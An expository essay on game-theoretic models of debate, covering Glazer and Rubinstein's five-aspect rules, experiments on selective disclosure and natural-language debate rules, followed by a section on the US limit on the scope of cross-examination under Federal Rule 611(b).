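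Glazer and Rubinstein argue that the cooperative principle makes no sense in a debate, because the listener has to allow for the possibility that a debater is trying to manipulate her. Rubinstein illustrates the point with a player who hides a coin in one hand, wins if his opponent guesses wrongly, and announces that the coin is in his right hand. The opponent learns nothing from this. (Some readers of Grice think he meant "cooperative" thinly enough to cover strategic exchanges as well, in which case the disagreement is partly about a word.)

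The listener can still infer from a reply of 3 to an opening of 1 that the second speaker did not have aspect 2, because he wants to win and would have shown it if he had. Self-interest plays the role here that goodwill plays in Grice's account, where a friend who knew the address would have given it because he wants to help. Unlike the second speaker, the coin-hider can make his claim whether or not it is true, so it proves nothing. The debate model replaces Grice's maxim of truthfulness with hard evidence, and without that evidence the listener could not draw the inference.

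This inference also differs from Grice's implicatures, which the speaker is at least willing for the listener to draw. The second speaker would much prefer that the listener not infer that he lacks aspect 2, but she will infer it from any reply he gives, or from his silence.

### What the students chose

Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already treat distant replies as admissions, and they gave questionnaires to students at Tel Aviv University. Besides the Bangkok question, they asked a second group to reply to a claim about Amsterdam. A third group had to choose an *opening* argument from the same four cities, as a check on whether some cities are simply more persuasive. Rubinstein's book has the full results:

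| City chosen | Reply to Bangkok (38 students) | Reply to Amsterdam (62 students) | Opening argument (24 students) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manila | 50% | 3% | 21% |
| Brussels | 21% | 78% | 33% |
| Mexico City | 19% | 15% | 21% |
| Cairo | 11% | 5% | 25% |

Manila ranges from 3 per cent to 50 per cent depending on the city it is given in reply to, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance. But the groups are small, and Brussels was also the most popular opening, so part of its success against Amsterdam may be unrelated to distance.

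A student might also have chosen Manila because he thinks neighbouring cities tend to move together. Bad news from Bangkok would then suggest a regional decline, and good news from Manila would be direct evidence against it. That would be a sound reason to prefer Manila that has nothing to do with admissions. Glazer and Rubinstein tried to rule it out with a question about two television channels. An expert has reported which channel is better on each of the five weekdays. The opponent cites Tuesday's report, and the student can reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69 per cent of 58 students chose Wednesday. If either day mattered more to viewers, Rubinstein would have expected it to be Thursday, because that is the last working day in Israel.

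In a later questionnaire, Glazer and Rubinstein described a friend praising the musician on the far left of a band. About 66 per cent of students preferred to reply that the musician second from the left was terrible, rather than the one fourth from the left. Glazer and Rubinstein think a listener would take a reply about the fourth musician as an admission that the musicians in between were good.

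These answers are consistent with that reading but don't establish it. The natural equilibrium doesn't even predict the television result. In a working week that runs from Sunday to Thursday, an opponent who starts with Tuesday has conceded Sunday and Monday, so the other channel needs only one more day, and Thursday would do as well as Wednesday. The students may just have felt, out of manners or habit, that a reply should stay close to what it answers.

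They were also answering a hypothetical question as debaters, with nothing at stake, so their choices show what they thought would persuade somebody else. It would take a different experiment to find out whether a listener would be less persuaded by Thursday, and whether she would infer anything about Wednesday. Glazer and Rubinstein say that their intuition needs more experimental work.

### Whether people hold silence against a speaker

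Economists have run such experiments, though on disclosure by a single speaker rather than on debates. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a game in which a sender privately learns a number and can reveal it or keep quiet, but can't lie. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the number, while the sender earns more the higher the guess is.

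In theory, nobody can gain from silence in this game. If the numbers run from 1 to 5, a sender with a 5 reveals it, so silence means at most a 4. A sender with a 4 then does better to reveal it too, and so on down to 1, until a sensible receiver treats silence as a 1. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. This benefited them because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, unless they got repeated feedback on the results of earlier rounds.

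An unlisted reply differs from plain silence because the listener sees one piece of evidence while another is missing. That contrast might make her more suspicious. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played the game with one secret number from 1 to 5. The other half played with two independent numbers, and the sender could reveal both, one or neither. No one received feedback.

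Senders with two numbers revealed 33.4 per cent of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5 per cent in the game with one number. When Farina and Leccese asked senders what they expected, they said receivers would be more suspicious of a withheld number in the game with two, especially if the other number was revealed. But the receivers were no more suspicious. In both games, they guessed close to 3 for a withheld number, which is the average of the numbers from 1 to 5. Judging by the disclosure rates, the withheld numbers actually averaged less than 2.

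This complicates the questionnaire results, because the students who chose Manila and Wednesday were in the senders' position, and senders in this experiment were wrong about how the other side reasons.

People do better when they know how much a speaker had to choose from. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 students at Columbia and New York University play a game with a red or a yellow urn. Balls marked A made up 45 per cent of the red urn and 10 per cent of the yellow one, and the rest had one of three other letters. The sender knew the colour, saw some balls drawn from the urn, and could show the receiver one of them, or up to three in some sessions. Senders earned more when receivers thought red was more likely.

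If the sender had only one ball to show, an A should make the receiver about 82 per cent confident of red. If the sender picked the best of ten balls, the figure should be about 60 per cent, and with fifty balls it should be barely above 50, since even a yellow urn almost always yields an A in fifty draws. Receivers became more sceptical as the number of balls grew, so they understood that the sender was selecting. But they were still too optimistic in every version of the game, even after fifteen rounds of practice with the full facts revealed at the end of each round.

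When the urn was yellow, a minority of senders consistently avoided showing the balls that would mislead the receiver most. A listener facing such senders can reasonably be somewhat less suspicious than the theory recommends, but the receivers' guesses were too high even allowing for this.

Under the five-aspect rule, the harm from a listener's naivety depends on whether she applies the table or judges for herself. If she looks up the winner in the table, she doesn't have to infer anything, and there are three mistakes however naive she is. The debaters only have to believe that she will use the table. If she judges for herself and takes each exchange literally, then unless one side has nothing to show, she sees one aspect on each side and can only guess. On average, she would be wrong in 15 of the 32 states.

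Reasoning only partway can also mislead the listener. Suppose the opener shows 2 and the second speaker replies with 5. She may notice that the second speaker skipped 3, the first listed rebuttal, and conclude that the opener holds both 2 and 3. If she stops there, she will think the opener is right with probability 0.75 and rule for him. But an opener who also held 1 would have opened with 1, and one who also held 4 would have opened with 3. The only possible state is therefore {2, 3}, and the opener is wrong. To get this right, she must consider what each debater would have done if he held evidence that neither mentioned, which is harder than the task Farina and Leccese's receivers failed.

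Feedback seems to help, but a listener who decides a single debate and never learns the truth won't get any. She could instead be told the rule and what to conclude from it: "if he answers 1 with anything but 2, take it that 2 is against him." Some AI debate designs include a similar instruction, which tells the judge to treat conceded objections as valid.

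## Stating the rule in ordinary words, and what is lost

Nobody seems to run a debate by the optimal table. Glazer and Rubinstein's explanation is that people state real rules of debate in natural language, using a relation they already have in mind between the aspects. For the five cities, the obvious relation is being in the same part of the world, which separates Bangkok and Manila from Brussels, Cairo and Mexico City. The three-mistake table treats cities in the same region differently, so the listener couldn't state it in terms of regions and would have to name individual cities.

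"Stay in the same region" works for any set of cities and hardly needs explaining. She could read the five-line table aloud instead, but the debaters would have to memorise an arbitrary list, and she would need a new one for each subject. But she needs to know how much accuracy she gives up by using ordinary words.

### Far Eastern cities and the rest

A listener who can only distinguish two regions has 4 × 4 = 16 rules to choose from. She can accept no reply, a reply from one region, a reply from the other, or a reply from either, for each of the two kinds of opening. If she can name all five cities, she has 16 choices for each of five openings, which makes about a million rules.

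Suppose she requires a reply from the same region. If the opener shows Bangkok, only Manila can beat him, and if he shows Cairo, either Brussels or Mexico City can. He therefore wins exactly when he holds every city in one of the regions. This gives the wrong result in seven cases. He wins wrongly when he holds only Bangkok and Manila, and he loses wrongly in the six cases where he holds one Far Eastern city and two of the others.

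If she instead requires a reply from the *other* region, the opener needs every city in one region and at least one in the other. He never wins when he should lose, but he still loses wrongly in the same six states. He also loses wrongly when he holds exactly Brussels, Cairo and Mexico City, because his opponent can reply with Bangkok or Manila. This rule therefore also makes seven mistakes, and the other 14 rules all make more. Among rules that require the same kind of reply to every opening, the best always requires a Far Eastern city and makes ten mistakes.

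Glazer and Rubinstein point out that with only these two terms, the listener would do better to hear one speaker. The debate loses its advantage of three mistakes against the lone speaker's four. The best one-speaker rule needs only a division into groups of three and two, and the speaker can satisfy it with any of four pairs of cities. In the debate, an opening of Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City establishes that the opener holds all three, so the five openings amount to only two different tests.

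### Couples, neighbours and rankings

In their later exposition, Glazer and Rubinstein replace the cities with five people and try other vocabularies. In one example, the five are two married couples and a single person. The debaters can say "his partner" or "someone from the other couple", but they can't say which couple they mean.

Under one rule, a married person can be answered only with their partner, and the single person with any married person. The opener then wins if he holds both members of a couple. He wrongly wins when he holds a couple and nobody else (two states), and wrongly loses when he holds the single person and one member of each couple (four states). Another rule requires the opener to start with a married person and accepts only members of the other couple in reply. It also gives the wrong result in six states, and in all of them the opener loses when he should win.

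Glazer and Rubinstein give six mistakes as the minimum for this vocabulary, but one combination of its terms results in only five. Under this rule, the opener wins outright if he shows the single person, and otherwise the listener requires a reply from the other couple. The opener then wins if he holds the single person or at least three of the four married people. He never loses when he should win, and he wins when he should lose only in the five states where he holds the single person and at most one other.

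Being neighbours is another everyday relation. If the five people stand in a line and the reply must concern a neighbour of the person the opener chose, Glazer and Rubinstein count five mistakes. The opener wins wrongly if he holds only the first two people or only the last two. He loses wrongly with {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 5}. If the reply must concern someone who is *not* a neighbour, there are seven mistakes, and the only bare majorities that win are {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 5}.

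The difference disappears if the same five people sit around a table. The opener needs three people in a row when the reply must concern a neighbour, and one person plus the two sitting opposite when it must concern a non-neighbour. There are five trios of each kind, which together make up all ten bare majorities. Each rule's only mistakes are on the five trios that the other gets right. The two rules are the same except for the seating, because people two places apart become neighbours if everyone moves into the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4.

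The table below compares close and distant replies in each arrangement, including a division into groups of four and one, for which both requirements lead to nine mistakes.

| Arrangement of the five aspects | Mistakes if the reply must be close | Mistakes if the reply must be distant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of three and two | 7 | 7 |
| Groups of four and one | 9 | 9 |
| Two couples and a single person | 6 | 6 |
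| Circle | 5 | 5 |
| Line | 5 | 7 |

Closeness matters only on the line, where it shortens the list of possible rebuttals when the opener shows a person at either end. Each end person has one neighbour and three non-neighbours. Under the neighbour rule, an opener who shows person 1 has to hold only person 2 as well, so this opening wins him three of the ten bare majorities but makes one mistake. Under the opposite rule, he has to hold 3, 4 and 5 as well, so the opening is useless in a close contest.

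The listener can also use a one-directional rule, under which the reply must concern the next person in line and an opening about the last person always loses. This again produces five mistakes. The opener wins exactly when two people standing next to each other are on his side. Glazer and Rubinstein get the same five mistakes with a lone speaker who must show two successive aspects. In the debate, the opener shows only the first, and his opponent's failure to show the next one establishes the second.

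A ranking is much less useful. If the five people are ranked and the reply must concern someone superior to the person the opener chose, an opener who shows the top-ranked person always wins, because nobody is superior. An opener who shows anyone else wins only by also holding everyone above that person, including the one at the top. The outcome therefore depends only on who holds the top-ranked person, and the listener makes ten mistakes. If the reply must instead concern someone inferior, the outcome depends only on who holds the bottom-ranked person, and the listener again makes ten mistakes.

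In the ranking example, the accepted replies depend on the opening, yet the listener does no better than with a fixed list. Such dependence helps only if different openings let the opener prove different things. In a ranking, every lower opening requires everything the top one does and more, so the opener never gains by choosing a lower one. On the circle, each opening tests a different trio. The count is the same whether the members of a trio sit together or apart.

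### The optimal rule in one sentence

Glazer and Rubinstein write that the optimal rule "cannot be described using natural language". That is true of each vocabulary they try, but combining two ordinary distinctions is enough to state the rule. If the debaters can refer to husbands and wives as well as to couples, the listener can announce: "Answer a husband with his own wife, a wife with the other husband or the single person, and the single person with either wife."

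Under this rule, the opener wins if he holds a complete couple, the single person and both wives, or the single person, one wife and the other wife's husband. If we number the first husband and wife 1 and 2, the second husband and wife 3 and 4, and the single person 5, these are the five sets of aspects that win under the optimal table. The rule therefore makes the same three mistakes. It wrongly decides for the opener when he holds either couple and nobody else, and wrongly decides against him when he holds the two husbands and the single person.

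This sentence uses closeness in one place but not in another. Under it, a wife rebuts her husband but not the reverse. Nobody would guess the rule, and nothing in its wording explains why it works. So the loss of accuracy in the earlier examples comes from wanting a rule that people find natural, as well as one they can state.

A more natural rule than dividing the cities into two regions is to reply to each city with the nearest of the other four. Bangkok and Manila are nearest to each other, as are Brussels and Cairo, and the nearest city to Mexico City is Brussels. The opener then wins if he holds both cities in any of these three pairs. He wins wrongly in the three states where he holds one pair and nothing else, and loses wrongly in the two where he holds Cairo, Mexico City and one Far Eastern city. That makes five mistakes, two fewer than the best rule based on regions.

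The nearest-city rule is also close to an optimal rule. Two of its openings are redundant, since showing Manila tests the same pair as showing Bangkok, and showing Cairo tests the same pair as showing Brussels. If the listener instead accepts Cairo or Mexico City as a rebuttal to Manila, and Bangkok or Mexico City as a rebuttal to Cairo, the opener can win both of the states he wrongly lost before, and the total drops to three. But the listener then has to explain why Manila is a valid rebuttal to Bangkok when Bangkok isn't one to Manila.

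### What people expect without being told

An unannounced rule can work only if debaters guess it, which gives closeness an advantage. *Economic Fables* reports a larger version of the Bangkok questionnaire, with about 600 students. According to *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps*, 51 per cent chose Manila as the best reply to Bangkok and 23 per cent chose Mexico City. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 71 per cent chose Brussels.

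The Amsterdam result fits the nearest-city rule better than the rule about regions. If students were only distinguishing the Far East from the rest of the world, Cairo or Mexico City would have been as good a reply to Amsterdam as Brussels. The students seem to have been thinking about distance.

Even so, almost half of them did not choose Manila. All four cities were available to them, so under an unannounced nearest-city rule they would have lost a debate they could have won. A listener who wants the benefit of the rule should still announce it to the debaters. A rule based on closeness is shorter to state and easier to remember, and debaters who miss the announcement are more likely to follow the rule anyway.

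### Natural rules for 21 aspects

Chevaleyre and Maudet looked for rules that a listener can state simply when there are many more than five aspects. Besides their two simplest rules for one speaker, they tried dividing 21 aspects into groups and letting the speaker win by showing three from the same group. This rule generalises the best five-aspect rule for one speaker, which uses groups of three and two.

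In what they describe as limited experiments, the error rate fell as the number of groups rose, from 47 per cent with three groups to 36 with five, 26 with six, and 21 with seven groups of three. These rules are simple enough that the error rates can be calculated exactly by counting. With groups as equal in size as possible, the exact rates are somewhat higher, at about 49, 39, 32 and 27 per cent.

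Both sets of figures show the same trend. Almost any speaker can find three favourable aspects in some group of seven, so meeting the requirement proves little. In a group of three, all three aspects must favour him. With seven such groups, he wins when he should lose in about 19 per cent of all states, and loses when he should win in about 8 per cent.

The result for seven groups of three also holds for a debate with a rebuttal. Suppose the opener shows a single aspect, and the second speaker wins if he can show another from the same group of three. The opener then wins exactly when he holds a complete group, as the lone speaker does. The error rate is again about 27 per cent (compared with 41 per cent for a single named aspect), but the listener hears at most two arguments instead of three.

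With 21 aspects, requiring the reply to come from the same group as the opening matters a great deal, because it leaves only two possible rebuttals. If the listener accepted replies from any other group instead, 18 aspects would rebut each opening. The opener would have to hold all 18 as well as the aspect he showed, so he would lose nearly every debate and the listener would be wrong almost half the time. But the members of a group don't have to be alike. The listener could form the groups at random and get the same 27 per cent, provided everyone knew the groups.

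More complicated rules can have lower error rates if the speaker may show more aspects. Chevaleyre and Maudet also tested randomly generated rules, each a collection of sets of aspects. The speaker won by showing all the aspects in any one set. With 100,000 sets of nine aspects, the error rate was about 8 per cent. No listener could explain such a rule in words, and nine aspects is close to the eleven that would prove a majority outright.

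### Criteria that have nothing to do with the subject

The politician who prefers examples from countries with seven-letter names is also stating a rule in ordinary words. The random criteria that Heckett and Conitzer analyse are far more accurate but practically impossible to state. We can measure the difference in accuracy using their two economists, who have 32 and 8 examples to choose from.

| Rule for choosing the winner | Chance of a wrong ruling |
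| --- | --- |
| More examples from countries with seven-letter names | about 10% |
| Fourth example comes earlier in the alphabet | about 2% |
| Higher place in a random ranking of all sets of four | about 0.19% |
| Randomly marked sets of four | at most 0.0035% |

The first figure assumes that each example has an independent one-in-ten chance of coming from a country with a seven-letter name, and that a coin toss settles ties. Ties cause about half of the errors. Each economist has at least a fair chance of finding at most one or two suitable examples, so the comparison is rather imprecise.

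Under the alphabetical rule, each economist submits the four examples whose countries come earliest in the alphabet, using dates to break ties within a country. Neither needs to know what examples the other has. The politician compares the last example on each list and rules for the economist whose last example comes earlier. If we put all 40 examples in one alphabetical list, the economist who has 8 of them wins only if at least four of the first seven are his. When alphabetical order is unrelated to productivity, the chance of that is 375,880 in 18,643,560, or about 2 per cent.

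Comparing only the first example on each list would be much worse, because the economist with 8 of the 40 examples would have the earliest one 20 per cent of the time. Comparing the fourth example on each list makes a lucky draw less likely to determine the result.

Heckett and Conitzer's random ranking has a lower error because it ranks complete sets of four examples, and one side has four times as many examples as the other but about 514 times as many sets. If the side that should win has *w* possible submissions and the other side has *l*, the side that should lose has the top-ranked submission with probability *l*/(*w* + *l*), which is 70/36,030 here. The politician needs a ranking of roughly 65 million sets for each economist to get this extra accuracy.

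Marked sets do even better. If the weaker side has *y* marked sets and the stronger side has *x*, each of the stronger side's sets beats all *y* with probability 2⁻ʸ, because a random draw settles each contest between marked sets. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 2⁻ʸ)ˣ. With 160 marked sets against three, that chance is less than one in a billion. Against five, it is about 0.6 per cent, but the weaker economist very rarely has that many.

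Both error bounds apply to debaters who submit at the same time, and they are not very informative about close contests. If the listener applies a random ranking to the five-aspect debate, with one argument from each side, the side with the top-ranked aspect wins. The listener then makes the same ten mistakes as with the ranking of people, because the better-supported side often has only three of the five aspects.

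Heckett and Conitzer note that their framework can also represent debates with turns if the listener treats the second speaker's complete plan, with a reply for every possible opening, as a single submission. But she sees only the reply to the opening that was actually made, so she can't reward one plan and punish another that gives the same reply, even though a table of complete plans would let her. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their error bounds still hold under this limitation, so the very low figures for marked sets don't automatically carry over to openings and rebuttals.

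### Finding a rule and describing it

A limited vocabulary does help the listener in one way, because she can try every rule. With the two regions, she had 16 rules to compare. With 20 named aspects, there would be 2³⁸⁰ rules for one opening and one reply, far too many to check one by one.

Heckett and Conitzer show that finding a perfect rule is hard in general by turning a standard logic problem into a debate. The problem is to decide whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A condition might be "A is true or B is false". In some of the debate's scenarios, the first debater should win and can only assert that a particular variable is true or that it is false. A perfect rule must make one of those assertions a sure winner, which amounts to choosing a value for the variable. In the other scenarios, the second debater should win, but can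 do so only by pointing to a variable whose chosen value satisfies a given condition. A perfect rule therefore exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution, so a fast general method for finding perfect rules would quickly solve every problem of this kind.

That result does not rule out easy special cases, and a short description might make a case easy. Heckett and Conitzer ask whether large debates have natural compact descriptions, and when debaters given a compact description of the rule will respond nearly optimally. The second question also matters for everyday categories, because all the counts above assume that everyone agrees which cities belong to the Far East and who is whose neighbour. A debater who misjudges the boundary can lose with a reply he thought was acceptable, and categories such as the "subject matter" of a witness's testimony have much less definite boundaries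 than those on a map.

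## The limit on cross-examination in court

In the federal courts and many states, a lawyer who questions the other side's witness is supposed to stay within the subject matter of the testimony the witness has already given. American lawyers have argued since at least the 1840s about where that subject matter ends.

At a trial, the side that brought the case presents its evidence first, and then the defence presents its own. vLex's *Proof at Trial* explains that the first side may then answer the defence's evidence (rebuttal), and the defence may answer that rebuttal (surrebuttal). The lawyer who calls a witness questions them first (direct examination), and then the opposing lawyer questions them (cross-examination). The first lawyer can then ask further questions (redirect), and so can the opposing lawyer (recross). New York State Courts' *Scope & Manner of Examination of Witnesses* limits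 redirect to what came up on cross-examination, and recross to what came up on redirect.

Cross-examiners can usually ask leading questions, which suggest their own answers ("You saw her drink four beers, didn't you?"). On direct examination, lawyers normally have to ask non-leading questions ("What did you see her drink?"), because a friendly witness might agree with whatever the lawyer suggested.

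Under Federal Rule 611(b), cross-examination may cover "the subject matter of the direct examination" and "matters affecting the witness's credibility". This scope-of-direct rule has an exception: "The court may allow inquiry into additional matters as if on direct examination." A lawyer who gets this permission normally can't ask leading questions on the new topic unless the witness is hostile to his side.

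The current wording dates from December 2011, when the rules committee rewrote all the evidence rules in a plainer style. The committee said in its note that it did not intend to change the result of any ruling. Arguello (2023) lists the rules amended in 2023 and 2024 in *2023-24 Supplement to Evidence*, and Rule 611 is not among them. In April 2026, Chief Justice Roberts sent Congress a single amendment, to the hearsay definitions in Rule 801, to take effect on 1 December. When Furman (2025) described the committee's work in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the proposals out for public comment concerned past convictions and machine-generated evidence.

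### How the federal rule came about

English courts let a cross-examiner ask about anything relevant to the case. Some American judges rejected this "wide-open" practice early on. In *Castor v. Bavington* (1841), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the purpose of cross-examination was to test what the witness had said. The defendant had tried to present his own defence through the plaintiff's witness, "untrammelled by the rules of a direct examination". Two years later, in *Floyd v. Bovard*, another Pennsylvania case, the court remarked that it was difficult to find a reason for the English decisions. If a witness knew facts that helped both sides, each side could call him to testify to the facts that helped it, and the other could then cross-examine him on that testimony.

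Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court gave the best-known early statement of the American rule in *Philadelphia and Trenton Railroad v. Stimpson* (1840). James Stimpson had patented a way of taking railway carriages around tight curves, and he sued a railway company for using it. While cross-examining one of the company's witnesses, Stimpson's lawyer got testimony that another railway had paid Stimpson's side for the invention. The company did not object at the time but later wanted to explain the payment away.

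Story wrote that the company could have kept the answer out by objecting. A party could cross-examine only on "facts and circumstances connected with the matters stated in his direct examination", and had to call the witness as his own to ask about anything else. Story called this principle well established, "although sometimes lost sight of in our loose practice at trials".

His remark did not decide the case, since nobody had objected to the question. Chief Justice Bartley pointed this out in *Legg v. Drake*, an 1853 Ohio case, and observed that the authorities still disagreed. But the narrower practice spread. By the time Congress considered the Federal Rules of Evidence in the early 1970s, the federal courts and 39 states followed it, according to the House report reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence*.

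The committee that drafted those rules kept the traditional limit on cross-examination in its 1969 draft but later dropped it. The version the Supreme Court sent to Congress allowed questions on any matter relevant to any issue, unless the judge chose to limit them. The House Judiciary Committee restored the 1969 text, the Senate committee agreed, and the rules became law in January 1975.

Capra, in *Advisory Committee Notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence That May Require Clarification*, describes this as reversing a presumption. The judge makes the final decision under both versions, but they differ in what happens if the judge does nothing. Capra also warns that the explanatory note publishers still print beside Rule 611(b) can mislead lawyers, because the drafting committee wrote it to defend the version that Congress rejected.

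### The case for the limit and its critics

The drafting committee listed three traditional reasons for the limit, and *Finch v. Weiner*, a 1929 case, illustrates all of them. Lewis Finch was a passenger in a car that collided with Philip Weiner's truck. Finch's lawyer began by calling Skinner, the Weiner employee who drove the truck, and asked only whether he had been working for Weiner at the time and whether he could identify an accident report. On cross-examination, Weiner's lawyer got Skinner's full account of the collision, which favoured Weiner. The Connecticut Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

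One reason for the limit was that a party vouched for any witness he called. The law treated him as standing behind the witness's honesty, so it seemed unfair to make him stand behind answers to questions that only his opponent had asked. The committee replied that courts no longer believed in vouching, and that Rule 607 rejected the idea. (Under that rule, any party may attack the credibility of any witness, including one he called himself.)

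That reply answers the legal doctrine, but jurors might still be impressed when a plaintiff's own witness contradicts him. Hinman (1929) gave weight to this in *Finch v. Weiner*. Weiner had been able to give the jury his version at the start of the trial, through a witness whom Finch had called "and in a sense vouched for".

Another reason for the limit was that lawyers could use cross-examination to ask friendly witnesses leading questions. Skinner worked for Weiner, so Weiner's lawyer could have expected him to be friendly. If Weiner had called Skinner himself, his lawyer would normally have had to let Skinner tell the story in his own words. In an unlimited cross-examination, the lawyer could have suggested the whole story to him. The committee thought judges should deal with this directly, by deciding when testimony called for leading questions. A judge can forbid them when the cross-examiner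 and the witness are on the same side, without ruling out any topic.

The remaining reason, and the one that persuaded Congress, was orderly presentation. Capra explains this as letting each party present its evidence in its own order, without distraction from the other side. In *Finch*, the jury heard the defence's story before it had heard most of the plaintiff's, and Hinman thought this was likely to confuse the jurors and weaken the effect of the plaintiff's evidence. The committee accepted that order mattered but doubted that appeal courts could usefully supervise it.

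The committee's main argument against the limit came from the evidence scholar Charles McCormick, who thought the other considerations were about evenly balanced but opposed the limit because it wasted time. He wrote that a wide-open rule gives lawyers little to argue about, while the limit produces "continual bickering" over what the direct examination covered. Lawyers then repeat the argument on appeal. McCormick quoted an American Bar Association committee that had complained in the 1930s that some appeal courts were ordering new trials merely because a lawyer had raised a topic too early.

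Congress responded by giving trial judges discretion to allow questions outside the subject matter of the direct examination. This probably helps in the federal courts, where, according to vLex's *Scope of Cross-Examination*, trial judges have great latitude and read "subject matter" very generously. But it has not ended the appeals everywhere. Oregon adopted the same wording as the original federal rule, and in *State v. Ramirez* (Rosenblum, 2008) the Oregon Court of Appeals held that a judge may allow questions outside the subject matter but may not forbid questions within it. It also held that whether a question falls within the subject matter is a question of law, which an appeal court decides afresh. The court reversed several robbery and weapons convictions because the trial judge had defined the subject matter too narrowly.

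*Finch* and *Ramirez* both led to new trials, one because the judge allowed too much cross-examination and the other because the judge allowed too little. Neither question would have been outside the permitted scope under a wide-open rule, which is roughly McCormick's point. But the strength of his argument depends on how often such disputes occur, which two cases cannot show.

### A witness to the traffic light

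Suppose two cars collide at a crossroads, and one driver sues the other. The plaintiff's lawyer calls a bystander, who testifies only that the light was red for the defendant. On cross-examination, the defendant's lawyer asks whether the bystander saw the plaintiff drinking in a bar an hour earlier. The question is relevant because a drunk plaintiff may share the blame, but the plaintiff's lawyer objects that it goes beyond the scope of the direct examination.

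On a narrow reading, the subject matter is the colour of the light, and the judge should sustain the objection because the plaintiff's drinking is irrelevant to that. *Finch* supports this reading, since Hinman wrote that when a party calls a witness on "some particular or formal point only", the other side must keep to that point.

On a broad reading, the subject matter is how the collision happened, or who was to blame for it, and the judge should allow the question. Capra's example suggests this reading. A man sues a bakery after one of its trucks kills his wife, and a neighbour testifies to seeing the accident. The bakery's lawyer wants to ask the neighbour about the husband's affairs, which might reduce the damages for the loss of his wife. Capra explains that the lawyer may not ask this because the direct examination concerned liability and the affairs concern damages. If the categories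 are as broad as "liability" and "damages", the light and the drinking both belong to liability.

The Oregon courts have a more precise test, but it does not settle the matter either. They let a cross-examiner bring out facts that rebut or modify an inference from the direct testimony if the facts are directly connected with it. In *Ramirez*, two men, Ramirez and Garcia, were on trial for robbing someone of a laptop at gunpoint. Garcia testified about what the two had done that night. Ramirez's lawyer wanted to ask him whether Ramirez had been high on methamphetamine, because Ramirez's defence was that he had been too intoxicated to form the necessary intent. The trial judge refused to allow the question. The appeal court held that it was within the scope of cross-examination, because Garcia had described Ramirez's conduct and the jury could infer Ramirez's intentions from it.

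The bystander at the crossroads has said much less than Garcia. From testimony that the light was red, jurors can infer that the defendant drove through it, and perhaps also that he alone caused the collision. The plaintiff's drinking doesn't rebut the first inference, but it weakens the second. So the judge still has to decide how much the testimony implies. A federal judge could probably rule either way without being reversed on appeal.

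The plaintiff's lawyer can easily lose the protection of the narrow reading. If he also asks the bystander how the plaintiff was driving, her condition becomes part of the subject on almost any view. In a drink-driving case that Willamette Law Online's *State v. Grubb* (2016) summarises, the defendant gave an account of when things had happened on the evening of his arrest. The prosecution was then able to bring in evidence that he had assaulted someone that evening, because the assault contradicted his timeline. The assault was a different set of facts from the ones he had described, but he had raised the issue of timing himself. (The Oregon court relied on the same principle as in *Ramirez*, so the principle was still in use eight years later, although the state had asked the court to reconsider the earlier decision.)

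The defendant's lawyer can ask whether the *bystander* had been drinking, whatever the direct examination covered. A drunk witness may have misjudged the light, so the question concerns credibility, and Rule 611(b) allows it.

Even if the judge sustains the objection to the question about the plaintiff, the jury may still hear the answer, because the defendant's lawyer can call the bystander as his own witness when the defence presents its case. Capra therefore calls the limit "a timing device". The judge could also allow the question immediately, as if on direct examination, but the lawyer would then have to ask what the bystander saw without suggesting the answer.

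The delay can do harm, because the bystander may have become hard to find or the jury may no longer remember exactly what he said. In a case before the Ohio Court of Appeals (1963), a village prosecuting a driver called his passenger to identify him. When the driver's lawyer tried to ask the passenger whether the car had been left of the centre line, the trial judge sustained an objection. The lawyer had to adopt the passenger as his own witness, so he could no longer hold the village to the passenger's answers. The decline of vouching has made that disadvantage less important.

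### States with other rules

Several states do not have the limit. Texas's Rule 611 allows a lawyer to cross-examine a witness on any relevant matter. The UNC School of Government's *Examination of Witnesses* (2023) gives the same rule for North Carolina. In Michigan, judges may limit questions on matters that did not come up on direct examination. Michigan Courts' *Examination & Cross-Examination* describes a case in which a judge properly did so because the questions to an expert were only marginally relevant.

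Kentucky's rule is almost word for word the draft that Congress rejected. Under the Kentucky Rules of Evidence's *Rule 611 Mode and order of interrogation and presentation* (1990), a lawyer may cross-examine on any matter relevant to any issue, though the judge may limit this in the interests of justice. But the lawyer may ask leading questions only on the subject of the direct examination. In the traffic-light case, a Kentucky lawyer could ask the bystander about the plaintiff's drinking straight away, but might not be able to ask him leading questions about it.

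This deals with the worry about leading questions without delaying any evidence. Lawyers can still argue about whether drinking is part of the subject matter, but less depends on the answer because the losing side only has to rephrase a question.

Minnesota keeps the federal limit for most witnesses but not for a defendant who testifies at his own criminal trial. *Rule 611. Mode and Order of Interrogation and Presentation*, published by the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, lets the prosecutor ask such a defendant about any matter relevant to any issue. The drafting committee explained in 1977 that only relevance and the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves, limit these questions.

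Defendants are treated differently because the prosecutor can't call them later. If the driver in a drink-driving trial chooses to testify only that the light was green, and the judge reads "subject matter" narrowly, the prosecutor can never ask him whether he had been drinking. vLex's chapter on scope recommends giving the prosecutor some leeway here, up to the point where the defendant's constitutional protection begins.

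It is harder to say where that point lies. A federal appeal court held in 1925 that a defendant could avoid questions about part of the crime by not mentioning it on direct examination. The committee that drafted the federal rules thought that ruling was inconsistent with a 1943 Supreme Court decision, but it declined to settle a constitutional question through a rule about the scope of questioning. Carlson (1973), in *Scope of Cross-Examination and the Proposed Federal Rules*, asked whether wide-open cross-examination of a defendant would be constitutional.

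The problem can also affect a defendant who wants to question someone else. Ramirez argued that he could not have called Garcia as a witness later, because Garcia was on trial too and would have refused to answer. In New York, the judge may have to allow wider cross-examination in a criminal case, where the defendant has a right to confront witnesses and present a defence.

### Comparison with the five-aspect rule

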